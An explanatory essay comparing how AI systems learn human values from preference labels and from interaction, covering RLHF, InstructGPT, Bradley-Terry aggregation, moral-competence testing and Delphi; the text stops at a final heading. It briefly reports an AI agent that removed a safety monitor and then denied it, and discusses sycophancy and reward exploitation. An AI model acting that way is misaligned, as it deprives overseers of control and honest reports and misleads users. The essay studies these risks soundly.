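# Learning Human Values from Interaction and from Preference Labels: What Each Can Capture

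## The two ways of learning values, and what there is to learn

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get a system to act on what people care about without anyone first writing it all down as rules. Researchers have two main sources of evidence. One is people's judgements, usually collected by showing them two outputs and asking which is better. The other is interaction, in which the system learns from how people act, what they ask for and correct, and how things turn out afterwards.

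To see the difference, suppose Ines asks a chat model whether she should tell her friend Tom that the novel he has spent six years writing is not good. Tom plans to quit his job in the spring and live on what the book earns.

A rater, someone a developer pays to compare outputs, sees this request beside two answers. One advises Ines to speak before Tom resigns and suggests gentle wording. The other advises her to praise his persistence and leave the bad news to the publishers. The rater, who has never met Tom and won't learn what happens to him, picks the first answer. The developer now has the request, the two answers and a record of which one the rater preferred. That record is a preference label, a person's recorded judgement that one output is better than another, or simply that an output is good or bad. The label is the same whether the rater chose the answer for its honesty, for its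 tact, or because the other one was too long.

Now suppose Ines keeps talking to the system for six weeks. She asks for a draft message, then strikes out the paragraph about Tom's prose and keeps the one about money. She mentions that she and Tom swapped manuscripts at university and made a pact never to flatter each other. She puts the conversation off twice. When she finally has it, Tom doesn't call for ten days, but then he does, and he keeps his job. Near the end, Ines writes that she used to think silence was kind in such cases and no longer does. A system able to use all this would have evidence of how she weighs Tom's feelings against his livelihood, of the standard the two friends set for each other, and of a change in her own view. It would also have a lot of evidence that is easy to misread. For example, Ines may have put the talk off because she thought it should wait, or only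 because she dreaded it.

### Rewards, policies and a missing number

Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number in return (the reward), and adjusts itself to collect more reward over the long run. The rule it uses to choose its next action or word is called its policy. In the board game Go, the reward is simple because a game ends in a win or a loss.

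*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) fits a language model into the same scheme. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. Given "The color of the sky", the model adds "is", then "blue", and the text after each addition is the next situation. But the reward is missing. No referee scores the model for answering Ines well, and qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to put into a formula.

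Researchers therefore learn the reward from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use preference labels to train a reward model, which scores an output by predicting how people would judge it. They then train the chat model to produce outputs that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of how someone acted to infer the reward they seem to have been pursuing. In Sun and van der Schaar's comparison of problem settings, both methods learn a reward instead of being given one, but RLHF learns it from preferences and IRL from behaviour. A system can also learn from behaviour without any reward. ALVINN, an early self-driving system, learned to copy human drivers, but this kind of copying reproduces a driver's moves without identifying what the driver wanted.

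Learning from interaction is broader than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It also includes learning from conversation, from the consequences of a system's own actions, and from working alongside a person. Researchers sometimes model this last case as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

### Where labels and interaction part

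A rater can judge what a stranger should do without risking anything, while Ines has to act. This is partly an advantage for the rater, because someone who would keep quiet in practice can still see that a friend ought to speak. People also act against their own decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that Aristotle called people "incontinent" if they give way to appetite or anger more readily than most. A system that learned only from these people's conduct would mistake their lapses for their values. However, a rater's preference for candour is weaker evidence of caring about it than Ines's decision to risk a friendship for it.

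When a system learns from interaction, its own actions affect the evidence it learns from. The rater's mark on those two answers stays the same whatever the model does later, but the system's advice to Ines can change what she does. If the system urges her to speak, she is more likely to speak, and her speaking then looks like proof that she valued candour all along. The system can choose actions that help it learn what she values, such as asking her a question or holding back to see what she does unprompted. Its influence also makes room for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them.

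A comparison also takes only a few minutes, so it captures a first impression of the advice. On the day Ines asked, no one could have recorded whether she would come to regret following it.

None of these distinctions is sharp. A user who taps a thumbs-up mid-conversation is both giving a label and taking part in an interaction. A developer could also wait a month before asking Ines to rate the advice, so that her label would reflect some of her experience.

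### One formula for both

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a single mathematical model for both labels and actions. It proposes that when people compare a robot's movements, demonstrate a task, push the robot's arm aside or switch it off, they are making a choice, more or less well, based on a reward that the robot cannot observe. To learn from such a choice, the robot needs to know which options the person had and how each option corresponds to its own behaviour.

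When a person compares two behaviours, the options are simply the two behaviours shown. With an off switch, the options are less obvious, because the person can only press it or do nothing. Doing nothing amounts to letting the robot finish what it was about to do. Pressing the switch amounts to choosing what the robot has done so far, followed by standing still. So a person who presses it has in effect compared these two courses of action and preferred the one in which the robot stops.

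The probability that a person picks option c is then

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, the sum runs over every option c′ that the person had, and β expresses how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options one unit of reward apart, someone with a β of 1 picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time; at a β of 5 the figure is above 99 per cent, and at zero the person might as well toss a coin. This is a human model, an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. Bayes' rule then lets the robot reason backwards from the choice: each candidate reward gains or loses credibility according to how probable it made what the person actually did.

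Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The candidate rewards put different weights on staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. Suppose a person is shown two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the one around it. If the person chose correctly, the robot can discard every reward under which walking on the rug is good. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. The robot learns more if the person demonstrates the same route, because the person could have walked anywhere, including to places short of the goal. The route is then evidence about the rug, the dirt and the goal together.

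As with the rug, how much a choice can teach about someone's moral values depends on what they turned down. If both answers to Ines recommend honesty and differ only in warmth, even a million labels on that pair would teach a reward model nothing about honesty.

With the common formula, a learner can also combine sources and work out which kind of evidence to ask for next. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative early on, when the learner knew little about the reward. Comparisons were better later, for fine adjustment, which is a reason to use labels and interaction together rather than treat them as rivals.

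It does not make them interchangeable, because what the robot infers depends on its model of the human. Jeon and colleagues warn that if that model is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. The risk grows when the robot has to guess which options the person had. To interpret Ines's delay correctly, a system would have to know whether she could really have spoken to Tom on Tuesday.

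Two further limits follow from the formula. First, it assigns a reward to each course of action, so two people who would rank every course of action alike end up with the same reward, even if one is motivated by loyalty and the other by fear of being found out. Second, the learner pools observations by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that one fixed reward produced them all. Ines changed her mind between the first week and the sixth, but the learner would treat her as having the same reward throughout and choosing a little erratically.

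### Six things a system might learn

This kind of reward can represent two sorts of moral content fairly well, verdicts and trade-offs. A verdict is a judgement that an act or answer is right, wrong, better or worse. A trade-off is how much of one good a person gives up for another. In the robot's case, the trade-off is how much the rug matters relative to the goal. In Ines's case, it is how much hurt to Tom she would accept for the sake of his salary.

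Reasons, the considerations that make an act right or wrong, are harder to learn. The philosopher Alison Hills has argued that knowing an act is wrong differs from understanding why. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses pure moral testimony, a moral claim made without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". Someone who trusts the speaker can come to know that the claim is true, but understanding why takes a set of abilities. Suppose the claim is that Ines should tell Tom, and the reason is that he is about to stake his living on a false belief. Ines understands why she should tell him if she can follow another person's explanation, give it in her own words, draw the claim from the reason, and identify the reason from the claim. She must also be able to do the last two in a similar case with different details, such as a sister about to put her savings into a failing café. Hills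 compares this understanding to know-how. People rarely get it just by hearing a conclusion, and have to build it up by practice.

A preference label resembles pure moral testimony but contains less information, since a click does not specify which moral claim it supports. However, a reward model fitted to many labels will also score requests that no rater saw, which at least resembles getting from a similar reason to a similar claim. There is also a case for deference. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and racism but is bad at recognising all but blatant cases. Jones thinks Peter should have believed the women around him when they called certain men sexist. Hills agrees that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, though she holds that this falls short of the moral ideal. A system with poor moral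 judgement may be in Peter's position, in which case good verdicts would be more useful to it than its own attempts to work out the reasons.

Other philosophers dispute the conclusions Hills draws from the distinction. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, holds that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong. She objects that a list of abilities to explain and infer cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. If she is right about experience, that is a point in favour of interaction, though what a machine goes through may not count as experience in her sense.

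Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, gives a different argument against the explanatory view. He imagines a hedge fund manager who is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising its price. The manager can explain why this would be wrong: he could not justify it to the people who would go without. But he does not see that as any reason to hold back, concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money, and goes ahead. To answer the objection that only the manager's motives are bad, not his understanding, Dishaw compares him with a manager who concludes that he should not raise the price and then gives in to temptation. The second manager's failing is purely one of motivation, whereas the first never drew the conclusion. On Dishaw's account, the first manager does not grasp how a consideration bears on what to do.

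The opposite case is close to Ines's. Anna, a journalist, is leaving for a dangerous region and wonders how much to tell her family. Her parents will lose sleep if they know the truth, but she cannot keep it from them without lying. She thinks it through and decides to lie. Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong decision. Anna therefore cannot understand why the right act is right, because she does not believe that it is. Yet she correctly treated her parents' worry as a reason for silence and the lie as a reason against it, so it would be harsh to deny her any moral understanding. A rater who compared her decision with the right one would mark hers as worse, and the label would not record how much she had got right.

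Dishaw offers his account as an addition to the explanatory one, and machines give some reason to want both. A chat model can write a sound essay on why flattery harms people and then flatter the next user who asks about a manuscript. The essay is some evidence that the model can explain the harm, but very little evidence that the harm guides what the model does.

Aristotle is the main source for the idea of practical judgement, the ability to act well in situations that no rule or example covers. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compares the virtues to crafts, because people learn to build by building and become just by doing just actions. Later he explains why general knowledge is not enough. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is healthy has a better chance. He also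 observes that young people can be excellent mathematicians, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because it deals with particular situations, which become familiar only through long experience.

For Aristotle, learning from experience also depends on the quality of that experience, so his view does not simply favor interaction over labels. On the encyclopedia's reading, a child's early life may or may not be rich enough to support later reflection, which is why a good upbringing matters so much. Similarly, a system that spends its early weeks among people who reward flattery gets practice in flattering them.

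The last two things to learn are local norms and value change. A local norm is a standard of conduct that holds in a particular group, role or relationship, like the pact between Ines and Tom, who owe each other blunt criticism that would be cruel from a colleague. Value change is the revision of a person's values through experience or reflection. Aristotle's picture of moral growth allows for it, since people come to ethics with what the encyclopedia article calls "a disorganized bundle of likes and dislikes" and have to work these into a coherent plan of life. A learner would serve them badly if it treated the bundle as final or reorganised it for them.

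### Performance, competence and how to tell them apart

Language models can produce moral explanations fluently, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the reasons in it led to the answer. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Aristotle made much the same distinction when he said that a person can write something grammatical by chance, or because someone prompted them, without yet knowing grammar.

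The "facsimile problem" is Haas and colleagues' term for the chance that a model merely imitates moral reasoning. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that the problem is acute because models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard moral test questions and experts' commentary on them. Testers therefore need cases that are new to the models, and the *Nature* paper includes one about artificial insemination in which a family's kinship becomes very complicated.

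Each of the six things to learn calls for its own test. The table uses variations on Ines's request.

| What the system should have learned | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | Pose new versions of the request in several wordings, and compare the answers with those of a panel of people |
| Trade-offs | Raise what Tom stands to lose step by step, find the point at which the advice changes, and compare it with Ines's own |
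| Reasons | Change a fact that matters (Tom has already resigned) and one that does not (it is a Tuesday); only the change that matters should move the advice and the explanation |
| Practical judgement | Give the system a long editing job in which the problem turns up unannounced and a key fact is missing, and watch whether it notices and asks |
| Local norms | Set the same exchange in a writers' group that forbids flattery and then at a family dinner, and let members of each group judge the answers |
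| Value change | Follow Ines for months, and check whether the system's predictions shift when her view does and whether its own advice pushed her |

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models' verdicts match human judgements on carefully prepared scenarios. Some of these evaluations are unreliable even as tests of verdicts. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not stand. Haas and colleagues point to models that gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a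 short open reply. Testers can't infer a model's values from verdicts that change with the labels, whichever way the model learned those values.

The most promising way to test whether a system responds to moral reasons is to swap relevant and irrelevant facts, as May recommends. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when it protects a surprise party, whatever the day of the week. A competent system's verdict should therefore depend on whether there is a party, not on the day. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a set of moral test cases, examines the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. This reasoning is closer to what Hills has in mind than a bare verdict is, but it is only partly transparent, and Dishaw's hedge fund manager would easily pass the test.

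Practical judgement has had the least attention. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing tests for giving the model a scenario with the moral features already highlighted, and for rarely checking whether it can tell that it needs more information. Ines's request also highlights the moral features, because she has already seen that there is something to decide. A better test would have her ask only for help with the invitations to Tom's leaving party, and mention the novel in passing.

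May does not believe present systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He also thinks nobody yet has the tests to establish whether a system has it, so his view is better taken as an informed opinion than as a finding.

With trade-offs and local norms, it is also hard to decide whose answer is correct. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism, and May and his co-authors suggest that building evaluations for particular cultures may take a worldwide effort. But a culture is much larger than a group of two people like Ines and Tom. No benchmark includes their pact, and a system could learn of it only from one of them.

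## Chat models trained on paid raters' comparisons

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, is the standard early example of a language model trained on people's comparisons. It began as GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text from the internet. When OpenAI's researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

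### Three stages and forty raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of training. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, raters ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict them all. The last stage used no raters. Instead, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored well. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model moved far from its first-stage version, because too much optimization for an imperfect score leads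 a model to exploit the score's errors.

OpenAI recruited about 40 raters through the contracting firms Upwork and Scale AI. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The raters had passed a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text. Researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Two raters agreed about 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater label most of the comparisons, so the data seldom showed where a second rater would have disagreed.

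Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where answers should use only information from the source text, InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, so it had learned more than the tastes of the 40 people who had, though the new raters came from the same vendors.

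The comparisons had little to do with morality. The raters mostly judged whether an output did what a customer had asked for, and nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing. On their form, they could mark that an output expressed a moral judgement, but not whether the judgement was sound. When labelling training data, they put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked them to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this took too much guessing about how people would use the text.

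When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and when InstructGPT was instructed to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. These are the results to expect from a model that has learned to comply, since one that had learned a standard of decency would have been less toxic than GPT-3 without being told.

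In one minor failure, InstructGPT learned to express uncertainty without learning the reason for doing so, which is to avoid misleading people about what you know. The researchers had told raters to reward outputs that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the raters rewarded hedging and the reward model picked that up. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

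### What laboratories add to the labels

One response is to write the reasons down. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model compares outputs against written principles and supplies many of the labels that raters used to give. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 and described the aim as having models exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address.

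Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Spec's new structure, which is built around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms. Under a chain of command that determines which instructions apply, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. A new section covers how the model should use conversations and memories to infer what a person intends, so the model is now also expected to do some learning from interaction.

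The revised Spec also addresses the gap between what people want now and what they would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage about a user who may come to regret sending an angry email. The model can point that out and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. Similarly, the model may remind Ines, the friend with the bad news about Tom's novel, that Tom resigns in the spring, but it may not conclude that she "really" wants to speak and steer her toward doing so.

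OpenAI does not simply tell its models to do good. According to its *our approach to the model spec*, a company that trained models to obey or refuse based on its own view of what is good for society would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The chain of command is meant to avoid this, but it does so only in part, because someone at OpenAI still has to write the outer limits.

Principles also need cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, for whom a rule gets its full meaning by being applied to one case after another. It asks whether anyone can specify in advance how to decide a truly new case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that every consideration supports, so they do not show what to do when the values conflict.

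A written principle includes a consideration and some explanation of why it matters, which a label leaves out, but a model may not act on the principle. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and says it is exploring new training methods. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a week earlier OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

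### Turning many choices into one score

Any developer who trains a reward model on comparisons has to turn many people's choices into a single score. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option case of the formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to all kinds of human choice:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here r is the reward, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the rewards to make the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. InstructGPT's reward model learned this way, with a loss of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) for each pair.

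Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to Ines. Answer A is short and warm. Answer B is longer because it explains how to check whether Tom could survive a year without a salary. Sixty raters slightly prefer A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth 0. The other forty have seen a family run out of money and strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth 0. Each rater picks the answer they like better, so A wins 60 comparisons out of 100. The reward gap that fits this is

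r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41,

in favour of A. But the mean utility of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and that of B is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The policy learns to give the answer that does less good on average. The fitted model in effect describes one typical person who wavers and leans a little towards A, and no such person was in the room.

Collecting more labels would not help. If B were worth only 1 to the forty, every label would be the same, but A would have the higher mean, 0.6 against 0.4. Less reliable raters would help, because strength of preference affects comparison data only through raters' inconsistency. If each rater chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the sixty would pick A only 73 per cent of the time, because they hardly care, while the forty would almost always pick B. A would then win about 44 comparisons in 100, and the reward model would favour B.

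### A hidden election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse the general effect of hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but is not among the reward model's inputs, such as who the rater was, what instructions they had, or how they felt that day. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

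*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that, when context is hidden, Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. With two options this matches a majority vote, but with three it may not. Suppose answer A has no warning, B has one, and C is a clumsily worded version of B. Sixty percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C. The other forty percent rank them B, C, A, because they prefer even a clumsy warning to none. A beats each of the others 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.6. B loses to A 60 to 40 but always beats C, so its count is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to both other answers.

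In this case the change happens to favour the answer with the higher mean utility. But if C had been a clumsy version of A, A would have gained instead. So the ranking of two pieces of advice can depend on which other outputs the developer included. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the sixty falsely ranked C above B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context only adds the same sort of random noise to every option, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by mean utility. Ordinary carelessness among raters is therefore fairly harmless. Disagreement does damage when it depends on what the output contains, as with the Pell Grant, and moral disagreement is usually of that kind. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons alone, as the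 example of the forty raters illustrates.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work on learned voting rules, draws on Dai and Fleisig (2024) to point out another mismatch: an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as the data come in. The theorem is better read as a warning about how pooled labels behave than as a forecast of any particular model's answers.

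As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each output instead of a single number. The distribution is wider for outputs that divide people than for those that everyone finds fairly good. They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They did not tell the reward model which criterion applied to each comparison. In one version of the method, the text of the outputs accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in reward on the helpfulness half and 77 per cent on the harmlessness half, but only 53 per cent when the two were mixed, which indicated that the model was missing relevant information.

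They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched raters' judgments about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
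|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution reduced the problem only when each answer was scored cautiously, by the bottom one per cent of its distribution, so that high marks from some raters could not make up for the terrible marks others would have given. This scoring rule is a debatable moral choice. It protects the low-income student in the Pell Grant case, but it also gives a near-veto to whoever objects most, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

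For Ines's two answers, a distribution would at best show the developer that people are divided. It could not show whether B is worth 10 or 1 to the forty. That requires other evidence, such as ratings on a scale or a record of what people give up to get the advice they want. Interaction can provide such a record, since it reveals the trade-offs that one person makes. But comparing the strength of different people's preferences is a problem for any method that pools them, including one that combines a million users' actions into a single reward.

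### Do the deeper objections spare interaction?

Some critics think the problems are more fundamental than the choice of voting rule. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates the problems that better methods could fix from those that call for something other than RLHF. The second group includes the impossibility of representing a diverse society with one reward function, and the difficulty of representing even one person's values that way. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) goes further and argues that any fixed formal statement of human values will fail as systems become more capable and more autonomous. It applies this argument to inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games as well as RLHF, so its objections are a good test of whether learning from interaction does any better.

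He takes one objection from the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some goods, such as liberty, mercy and honesty, have no common measure. A reward model gives every output a number, so it must rank any two outputs or treat them as exactly equal. Philosophers have a test for whether two options are equal. Suppose Ines cannot rank telling Tom against sparing him. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one, such as Tom sulking for nine days instead of ten, should make her prefer it. But she still cannot rank them, and no assignment of numbers can represent that.

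This applies equally to learning from interaction when the learner tries to find a single reward. A learner could instead keep separate scores for honesty and kindness and ask Ines when they conflict. Spizzirri replies that asking a person about every decision does not scale. He has a point about a chat model with a billion users, but an assistant that works with Ines for six weeks may face only one such conflict. People who agree with Berlin also still have to act, and they manage to do so without a common measure. Using a single number mainly damages the record, because a 60-40 split over a real conflict between two goods produces the same gap of 0.41 as a 60-40 split over a comma.

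Another objection is David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what people do entails a conclusion about what they ought to do. According to Spizzirri, a rater might choose one option over another because of a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and he concludes that no amount of further behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity.

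He conflates two problems here. The logical problem is that no number of facts about Ines's conduct can entail that she acted rightly, and the same is true of labels, conversations and a child's observations of its parents. This problem applies to everyone who learns morals from other people, so it is no reason to prefer one source of data over another. The other problem is finding out what a choice expressed, and more evidence does help with that. A whim is unlikely to last six weeks and survive ten days of Tom's silence. Interaction has an advantage here, though a developer could get some of it cheaply by asking raters to explain their choices.

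Written principles help with the logical problem in one respect, because "be honest" is already a claim about what ought to be done and doesn't have to be derived from raters' clicks. Spizzirri objects that the training signal is still a fact about whether an output matched the text. That seems right, but the objection applies only to how the model is trained.

He mainly criticizes reward models that stop learning. He argues that values change their meaning as AI systems change the world. For example, a developer trains a model to value transparency, understood as giving clear explanations. Later models can give clear explanations that do not match how they reached their answers. "Transparency" could then mean either clarity or faithfulness to the model's reasoning, which the old labels don't separate. He adds that retraining on new labels will not help, because people express them in the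 old vocabulary.

The example is good, but the last step of the argument is weak. People do acquire new concepts, and a rater who has learned to worry about plausible but false explanations can mark them down. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the second and third stages indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the current policy, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from earlier versions. A system that infers a reward from last year's driving records and never updates it can't learn new concepts either, even though it learned from interaction. The objection therefore applies to any system that stops learning, whether it was trained on labels or interaction.

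Continued learning also has a risk that fixed labels lack, and Spizzirri himself gives an example. An assistant learns to get consent before it acts. Over months it builds a rapport with its users, who then agree to things they would once have refused. If the assistant keeps updating on their consent, it will count this as success. Spizzirri does not claim that anyone has solved this problem. He accepts fixed specifications for limited tools under outside supervision, but argues against relying on them alone for autonomous systems.

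### One reward for everyone, or many

Using more than one reward partly answers the complaint about a single reward. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups, and giving more weight to a minority's labels when a text affects that minority most. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish between aiming for a model that presents the range of reasonable answers, one that takes on a particular perspective on request, and one whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. Poddar and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a short numerical description of each user from a few of their labels and feed it to the reward model, which can then score the same output differently for different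 people.

In the earlier example, this makes some of the hidden context visible. The sixty get the short, warm answer and the forty get the one about money, so neither group outvotes the other. For matters of taste, this nearly solves the problem. A system can also store a local norm like Ines and Tom's pact, if the user's labels happen to reveal it. But when a single answer has to serve everyone, as on a public information page about college grants, somebody still has to decide how much each group's preference counts.

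Personalisation can also turn into sycophancy. The revised Model Spec tries to separate the two. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but, as Newsroom America reports, the model should not infer that they want one merely from a prediction of what they would like to hear.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) doubt that even one person's preferences are the right target. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. Ines's case shows why that might matter. A model that had learned her preferences perfectly would give her advice that suits her, so if she hates confrontation, it might tell her to say nothing. That advice would also affect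 Tom, who is about to give up his salary, but he is not the user and has labelled nothing.

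## Moral judgements collected as labels

Delphi is a better test than InstructGPT of how much morality labels can capture, because InstructGPT's labels had little to do with morality. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Delphi to predict whether people would call an act good, wrong, rude or fine. They put it online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries.

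Delphi's labels are judgements of acts described in a line of text, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", while InstructGPT's are judgements of a model's outputs. The training is also simpler than RLHF, because Delphi learns to produce the judgement itself, without a reward model.

### A textbook for machines

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe their training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as a moral textbook. They assembled its 1.7 million examples from collections that crowdworkers had already judged. Most come from Social Chemistry, which draws about 104,000 everyday situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. A smaller collection, ETHICS, contributes clear-cut cases and excludes disputed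 ones like mercy killing. Another contributes stories with a moral and an immoral way to reach the same goal, and a fourth contributes social media posts marked for offensiveness.

People made fewer than 1.7 million judgements, because software turned each rule into several examples by rewording it, attaching it to a situation or reversing it. For example, reversing "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" gives "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", to which the correct answer is "no, it is kind". Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules became about 1.45 million examples this way. The crowdworkers were mainly educated, white and American, according to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work.

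Delphi was built from Unicorn, a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained on some common-sense questions. Moral judgement needs this sort of knowledge, because someone who knows nothing about electricity can't see what is wrong with telling a child to touch a socket with a coin. Training on the Norm Bank took about three days. Given an act, Delphi classifies it as good, bad, or up to the individual, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude".

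Most of a panel of three crowdworkers found Delphi's written answer plausible for 92.8 per cent of acts it had not seen. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with 30 examples in its prompt, while GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples. When Delphi had to choose among the three classes, it matched the crowd's label only 80.4 per cent of the time. Much of that drop comes from the unclear boundary between good and optional acts, such as eating apples. All these figures measure agreement with a crowd, so they do not show whether the judgements are right.

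### When the facts change

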